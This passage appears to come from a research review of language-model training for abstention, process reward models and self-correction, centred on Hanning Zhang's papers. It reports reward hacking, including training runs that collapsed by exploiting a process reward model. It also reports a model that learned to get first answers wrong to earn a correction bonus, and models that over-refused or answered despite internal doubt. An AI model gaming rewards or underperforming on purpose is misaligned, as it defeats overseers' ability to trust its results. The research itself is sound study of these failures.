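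Across 20 models, the share of such questions that a model declined ranged from nearly all on one dataset to almost none on a medical dataset. Llama models with 405 billion weights did hardly better than those with 8 billion. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning reduced correct refusals by 24 per cent on average in the two models that were compared with their original versions. These models often gave a definite answer even when their written reasoning expressed doubt. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly describes reasoning models that answer a problem even after internally detecting that it has no solution.

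Like FalseQA, much of the benchmark tests something other than missing knowledge. The models tested on it, including GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1, are also old by now, and the training experiments from 2026 mostly used open models with 2 to 14 billion weights. These results therefore don't show how often the leading models of late 2026 guess when they could decline.

Refusal can also depend on a particular prompt. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model trained on prompts, half of which included an instruction to admit ignorance. When the researchers removed the instruction from the test prompts, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. R-Tuning always asks the same question, "Are you sure", so its expressions of doubt could depend on that wording too. A model may also refuse unanswerable questions because it tends to refuse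 questions in general. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) compares several ways of matching training data to a model's knowledge, and the version that refused most often overall also caught the most unanswerable questions.

### Rewards for saying "I don't know"

TruthRL, the method that Wei and colleagues propose, uses reinforcement learning, which Schulman had recommended in 2023 for teaching a model when to hedge. A correct answer earns +1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1. If the model has a probability p of being right, the expected reward for answering is

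p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1.

The expected score is +0.6 at p = 0.8, so the model should answer, and −0.4 at p = 0.3, so it should decline. The break-even point is p = 0.5. If "I don't know" also earned −1, answering would never be worse than declining, even when the model had almost no chance of being right.

During training, the model gives several replies to each question, and the method reinforces those that earn a higher reward than the group's average. It therefore reinforces a refusal when the other replies are wrong and discourages it when enough of them are right. This target changes as the model learns, so it doesn't depend on labels that can go out of date. When Wei and colleagues added rewards based on a fixed list of what the model knew before training, the results got slightly worse, and they suspect the list had become outdated.

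Their comparison again uses the type of R-Tuning that replaces answers with "I don't know", here only when all 256 attempts at a question failed. With Llama 3.1 8B and no access to documents, the R-Tuning model got 19.9 per cent right and 33.5 per cent wrong on average, against 31.0 and 20.5 per cent for TruthRL. With Qwen2.5 7B, it gave slightly fewer wrong answers than TruthRL (11.3 against 12.9 per cent) but only about half as many right ones (9.8 against 18.6 per cent).

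The most striking difference came on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems unlike the training questions. The R-Tuning model refused 91.3 per cent of them, while TruthRL refused 2.7 per cent and got 84.6 per cent right. Training on short answers had probably damaged the R-Tuning model's mathematics, since ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of data cut accuracy from 83.0 to 16.3 per cent. If so, many of the refusals were appropriate, and the result is evidence against the whole training recipe, not only against its refusals.

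Other comparisons are less one-sided. In *REIN*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models with R-Tuning and with TruthRL for mathematics and common-sense reasoning. Their R-Tuning models answered 82 to 90 per cent of GSM8K questions. With Llama 3.1 8B, R-Tuning got 86.5 per cent of its answers right and TruthRL 77.8 per cent, although TruthRL answered almost every question. With Qwen2.5 7B, TruthRL answered more questions and got a larger share of its answers right.

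Researchers have also combined the approaches. In *Abstain-R1* (2026), supervised examples taught refusal more reliably than prompts did, and reinforcement learning worked best. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), the researchers first taught a small model to refuse questions it had got wrong, as R-Tuning-R does, and then used reinforcement learning. They expected this to beat a version with randomised teaching, but it did not.

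In theory, developers can also make a model more cautious by raising the reward for "I don't know", but tests of this have given mixed results. Rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 should put the break-even point at 25, 50 and 75 per cent. In Wei and colleagues' own test, refusals rose with the reward, from 15 to 24 to 34 per cent. But when Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained TruthRL models with the same three rewards, the answer rate varied by less than five percentage points in eight of nine settings. In the ninth, the model answered more questions as the reward for refusing increased.

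They also examined why TruthRL made fewer errors than the untrained model at the same answer rate. Of the questions that TruthRL refused, the untrained model had got about 84 per cent wrong. When they instead withheld the untrained model's most uncertain answers, about 85 per cent of those were wrong, so TruthRL's advantage came from answering more accurately. They therefore trained models only to answer correctly, and used a separate check of the model's hidden states to decide which answers to withhold. At equal answer rates, the average error rate was 1.5 percentage points below TruthRL's and 8.1 points below R-Tuning's, and users could still adjust the threshold for withholding answers.

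Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, found a similar advantage for a separate check, though not in every case. Their scoring rule lets the user set the required confidence, τ. A right answer scores 1 − τ, a wrong one scores −τ and a refusal scores 0, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above τ. At τ = 0.85, a right answer scores 0.15 and a wrong one scores −0.85.

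Researchers later trained a second copy of Qwen3 14B to judge the first one's answers on TriviaQA. Compared with using the original model's confidence, adjusted to match its actual accuracy, using the trained judge raised the answer rate from 20.2 to 30.9 per cent and cut the error rate from 23.0 to 14.5 per cent. Brief reinforcement learning brought no consistent gain. On Natural Questions, which was not in its training data, the judge still beat the original model's confidence but scored worse than refusing every question.

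## Papers on alignment tax, reward models and self-checking

The trained judge in the TriviaQA experiment is a reward model, a model that scores another model's output. Developers use reward models to choose among finished answers and to train the model that writes them. Several of Hanning Zhang's other papers present reward models or study what happens when a model trains on their scores.

### Alignment tax

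In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly. This can damage abilities the model already had, a loss researchers call the alignment tax.

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) measured the tax on OpenLLaMA-3B, one of the models from the R-Tuning experiments. Hanning Zhang was the tenth of 17 authors, and the paper appeared two months before R-Tuning. In each round of training after instruction tuning, the model generated several answers to each prompt, the reward model selected the best one, and the researchers trained the model on the selected answers. As the reward rose, the model got steadily worse at reading comprehension and at translating French into English. Its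 common-sense answers improved at first and then got worse too.

The most effective remedy was to average the model's weights from before and after RLHF:

θ_avg = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ,

where θ₀ stands for the weights before RLHF, θ for the weights after it, and α is a number between 0 and 1. For a given reward, this preserved more of the old abilities than almost any of the alternatives, which included stopping early and penalising changes to the weights. Mixing old pre-training text back into the training did worse on two of three benchmarks, even with four times as much old text as RLHF data. That was still only about 0.01 per cent of the pre-training text.

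Lin and colleagues then split the model's 26 layers into three blocks and averaged one block at a time. Averaging only the block nearest the input improved both the reward and the test scores. They argue that early layers do work every task needs, such as representing words, so the two sets of weights can make up for each other's failures there. Their final method, heterogeneous model averaging, gives each block its own α. It holds the mean of the three values fixed and searches for the combination with the highest reward.

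They also tried averaging on Zephyr-7B-β, a larger model that had already been through preference training. With a mean α of 0.2, its reading score rose from 37.47 to 38.93 and its translation score from 36.55 to 37.23. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred its answers to a reference model's 9.32 per cent of the time, up from 8.10. The gains are small, but the method needs no further training of the language model. The comparison leaves out the model from before preference training, so it doesn't show how much of the alignment tax the averaging recovered.

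### Scoring each step of a solution

An outcome reward model gives a multi-step mathematics solution a single score at the end, which doesn't show which step went wrong. A process reward model scores every step. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), process rewards give more detailed feedback but are harder to collect and easier to exploit when badly specified.

Labeling the steps by hand is slow and expensive. *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) starts from Math-Shepherd, a cheaper method that judges a step by how often a model can reach the right answer from it. Hanning Zhang shares first authorship with Pengcheng Wang.

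The researchers used problems from GSM8K and from MATH, a harder set. Two models with 7 billion weights each, Mistral and DeepSeek, wrote 15 solutions to each problem. Each model then wrote 16 completions from every step of its solutions, and the researchers counted how many ended in the known correct answer. This produced about 1.5 million labelled steps per model, which implies some 24 million completions from each.

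As in R-Tuning, the labels depend on what a particular model can do. A correct step gets a low score if the model can't solve the problem from there, and an incorrect step gets some credit if the model still reaches the right answer.

There are several ways to turn the count into a label. A "soft" label is the share of completions that are right, and a "hard" label is 1 if any of them is right and 0 otherwise. Zhang and colleagues proposed a score in between:

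r = (1/η) ln E[exp(η × outcome)],

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, E is the average over the 16 completions, and η is a positive number that the researchers choose. If 4 of the 16 completions are right and η = 2, then

r = ½ ln(0.75 × e⁰ + 0.25 × e²) ≈ ½ ln 2.60 ≈ 0.48.

The table shows how the labels compare for other counts.

| Right completions out of 16 | Soft label | New score, η = 2 | New score, η = 10 | Hard label |
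|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.72 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.86 | 1 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 1 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

As η approaches zero, the new score becomes the soft label, and as η grows without limit it becomes the hard label.

The formula comes from a standard feature of RLHF. Developers usually reward a model for good answers but subtract a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour, so that it doesn't lose what it already does well. Here the penalty is 1/η times a measure of how far the model has moved. The new score is the best result that a model could get from a given step after subtracting the penalty. In the example with 4 right completions and η = 2, the best compromise is a model that succeeds about 71 per cent of the time. Its penalty is about 0.23, so the score is 0.48. Zhang and colleagues point out that researchers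 can calculate the score from the original model's completions, without training the improved model.

The new score always rises with the share of correct completions, so it adds no information to the soft label. In the tests, a solution's score is that of its lowest-scoring step. A perfect reward model would therefore rank solutions in the same order whichever label it reproduced. Any advantage must come from how the labels affect an imperfect reward model's mistakes.

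To test the labels, Zhang and colleagues used them to train reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B. The Mistral and DeepSeek models then wrote 16 solutions to each training problem, and the researchers trained them on the solutions that the reward model scored highest. The table gives the percentage of test problems that each model solved.

| Labels for the reward model | Mistral, GSM8K | Mistral, MATH | DeepSeek, GSM8K | DeepSeek, MATH |
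|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 77.9 | 28.6 | 82.0 | 42.8 |
| Soft | 78.5 | 30.4 | 82.9 | 42.8 |
| Hard | 79.0 | 31.5 | 82.4 | 43.8 |
| New score | 79.7 | 32.5 | 83.4 | 44.7 |

The new score did best in every column, but on MATH with Mistral the hard labels had already produced 2.9 of the 3.9 points gained. Its lead over hard labels was between 0.7 and 1.0 points, and the standard deviations over repeated runs were between 0.3 and 0.8. (The paper's text gives the leads with Mistral as 0.5 and 0.8 points, but its table gives 0.7 and 1.0.)

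The choice of η may also have helped the new score. The researchers compared seven values and used 2 for the Mistral data and 10 for the DeepSeek data. Their published comparison uses the same test sets as the main results. Soft and hard labels are the two extremes of the same scale, so picking the best η between them on those tests would slightly favour the new score.

Zhang and colleagues also found reward hacking, in which a system gets high scores by exploiting the scorer's errors. This happened even when the reward model only chose among finished solutions, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the reward model overrates. With a small reward model of 1 billion weights, accuracy on 500 MATH problems was 37.0 per cent when it chose from 16 solutions and 36.3 per cent when it chose from 64. The paper calls this a drop of about 2 per cent, but the difference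 of 0.7 points is within the variation between runs.

They saw a similar problem when the 8B reward model judged solutions from OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B, a much stronger model than those that supplied the labels. Choosing from 8 solutions raised accuracy from 66.2 to 70.4 per cent, and choosing from 64 brought no further gain. With soft labels, accuracy fell from 69.3 per cent with 16 solutions to 68.3 with 64. One likely reason is that the labels came from weaker models, so the reward model may give low scores to steps that a stronger model could have finished.

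These accuracy figures are now out of date, but researchers still work on process rewards. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists entropy-regularised rewards among the later variants and describes process rewards for models that handle images and agents that work over many turns. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) explains that labels still come from people, sampled completions or automated judges. *GRAIL* (2026) adds that automatically made labels often give worse results. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that process reward models can be biased, miscalibrated and open to hacking, whereas a trustworthy check of the final answer is hard to exploit.

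*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan et al., 2026) suggests that the labelling method may not matter much for choosing answers. The researchers trained a process reward model without labelled steps or known answers, using a language model's own probabilities that each step was correct. They then used it to choose among eight solutions that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct generated for each problem. Its average accuracy on three benchmarks was 60.1 per cent, while nine supervised reward models scored between 60.0 and 60.8. Picking a correct solution whenever there was one would have scored 69.1.

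Two of the nine, both at 60.0, came from the open-source project RLHFlow. Hanning Zhang describes himself as the main contributor to its work on mathematics reward models, which he calls the first open recipe for process reward models that produce their judgments by predicting the next token.

The differences were larger when Gadetsky and colleagues used the reward models for reinforcement learning. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on a supervised process reward model collapsed through reward hacking in fewer than 50 rounds. Training on the unsupervised model ran to the end and reached 82.9 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 80.1 per cent for a reward that only checked final answers. With the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, however, training on the unsupervised model also ended in reward hacking.

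### Teaching a model to check its own work

In *Self-rewarding correction for mathematical reasoning* (2025), Xiong, Zhang and colleagues trained a single model to solve a problem, judge its own solution and revise it if the verdict was "wrong", which avoids running a separate reward model. Hanning Zhang shares first authorship with Wei Xiong and Chenlu Ye. The verdict resembles the "I am sure" of R-Tuning, except that a negative verdict leads to another attempt.

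Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the main model in the experiments, rarely produced the whole sequence unprompted, so the researchers collected it in parts. They sampled 50 solutions to each problem and eight verdicts on each solution, and kept one verdict that matched the known answer. They then told the model that its solution was wrong and sampled revisions, eight for each wrong solution and four for each right one. After filtering, three kinds of sequence remained:

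- a wrong solution, the verdict "wrong" and a correct revision
- a right solution, the mistaken verdict "wrong" and a revision that keeps the right answer
- a right solution and the verdict "correct", after which the model stops

When a sequence contains a mistaken verdict, the model trains only on the revision. It therefore learns to keep a correct answer that was wrongly judged incorrect, without learning to make that misjudgment.

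Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for a correct final answer and penalised it for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. The table shows the results as percentages of the 500 problems in MATH500. "Prompting alone" means asking the original model to correct itself, without extra training.

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500 | First answer right | Final answer right | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
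|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting alone | 65.4 | 51.4 | 1.4 | 15.4 |
| After training on the filtered sequences | 72.6 | 77.2 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 75.8 | 80.2 | 4.8 | 0.4 |

Without training, self-correction did far more harm than good, because the model changed answers whether or not they were right. The trained model almost never changed a right answer to a wrong one. A stricter comparison is with a model that had the same kind of reinforcement learning but gave only one answer. That model solved 79.4 per cent of MATH500, and self-correction improved on it by less than a point there, by 3.9 points on OlympiadBench and by 5.3 on Minerva Math. Self-correction also used more tokens.

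The model was much better at recognising its correct solutions than its wrong ones. On MATH500, it identified 98.6 per cent of the correct solutions but only 47.6 per cent of the wrong ones.

In a separate experiment on MATH, Xiong and colleagues compared self-checking with an external reward model, using a version of Llama 3 and no reinforcement learning. The external model's verdicts raised accuracy from 36.2 to 39.2 per cent, while the self-checking model improved from 37.1 to 40.3. The self-checking model's higher final score came from better solutions and revisions, not better verdicts. When its verdicts guided the original Llama model, accuracy reached only 38.9 per cent, just below the result with the external model.

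The model wrote all of its own training text, but training relied on known correct answers to filter the sequences and set the reward. The model worked without them only at test time. A badly designed reward rule can produce bad behaviour even when the answer check is reliable. When the researchers gave 1.5 points for correcting a wrong first answer and 1 point for any other correct final answer, the model learned to get the first answer wrong. After 150 training steps, 18.6 per cent of first answers and 77.6 per cent of final answers were correct.

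In a later paper, *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) estimated how much accuracy would rise if a system kept sampling answers until a verifier approved one. Across nine sets of tasks, the gains were smallest when a model checked itself and largest when the verifier came from another model family. One possible reason self-checking helped least is that newer reasoning models already check their work. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 per cent of Qwen3's answers but in only 1 to 2 per cent of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

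By late 2026, self-correction could help without special training. In *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction*, Zou, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested four recent models from DeepSeek, Qwen and OpenAI on 170 competition problems. A simple loop of self-criticism and revision raised the models' average accuracy from 42.2 per cent on first answers to 50.3 per cent.

Their own method raised it to 63.8 per cent. It breaks a solution into claims, checks them in order with tools such as equation solvers, and restarts from the first claim that fails. It corrected 152 wrong answers and made 5 right ones wrong. With one of the DeepSeek models, it used about two and a half times as many tokens as the simple loop. Checking individual steps therefore remains useful, and part of the checking can be done by software that doesn't miss the same errors as the model.

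### Rewards for long answers

A program can often check the answer to a mathematics problem, but no such check exists for a summary. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *OpenGenAlign*, built a set of 33,000 answer pairs for training reward models on longer writing. Hanning Zhang is the sole first author and did the work during an internship at NewsBreak. The tasks are answering questions from web pages, describing restaurants from structured data and summarising BBC articles. OpenAI's o3 model compared the two answers in each pair on four measures:

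- hallucination: whether the answer keeps to the supplied text
- comprehensiveness: whether it covers everything relevant
- verbosity: whether it is concise
- attribution: whether it cites its sources, which applies only to the web questions

o3 judged each pair three times, and the majority verdict became the label. On a sample of 300 pairs, it agreed with human annotators 81 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained a reward model R on the usual assumption that

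P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))),

so that a lead of one point means a 73 per cent chance of being preferred. Their model picked the same answer as o3 in 85.9 per cent of test pairs, against 78.1 per cent for the best existing reward model they tried.

This covers unsupported claims only in part. Hallucination here means departing from the supplied text, so a true fact from the model's own memory counts against an answer, but repeating an error in the source does not. The labels also combine all the measures into one preference. The instructions to o3 put the most weight on hallucination and comprehensiveness, but an answer with an unsupported claim can still win if the other answer is worse overall. The 85.9 per cent therefore doesn't measure how often unsupported claims are detected. Earlier researchers had rewarded models for abstaining, but none of these measures explicitly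 rewards a model for saying that the text doesn't contain the answer.

Hanning Zhang's next project returned to answers that software can check. *PhysProver* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), on which he is one of four joint first authors, used the proof checker Lean as the source of reward for a 7B model. The share of 250 physics lemmas that the model could prove within 16 attempts rose from 34.0 to 36.4 per cent.
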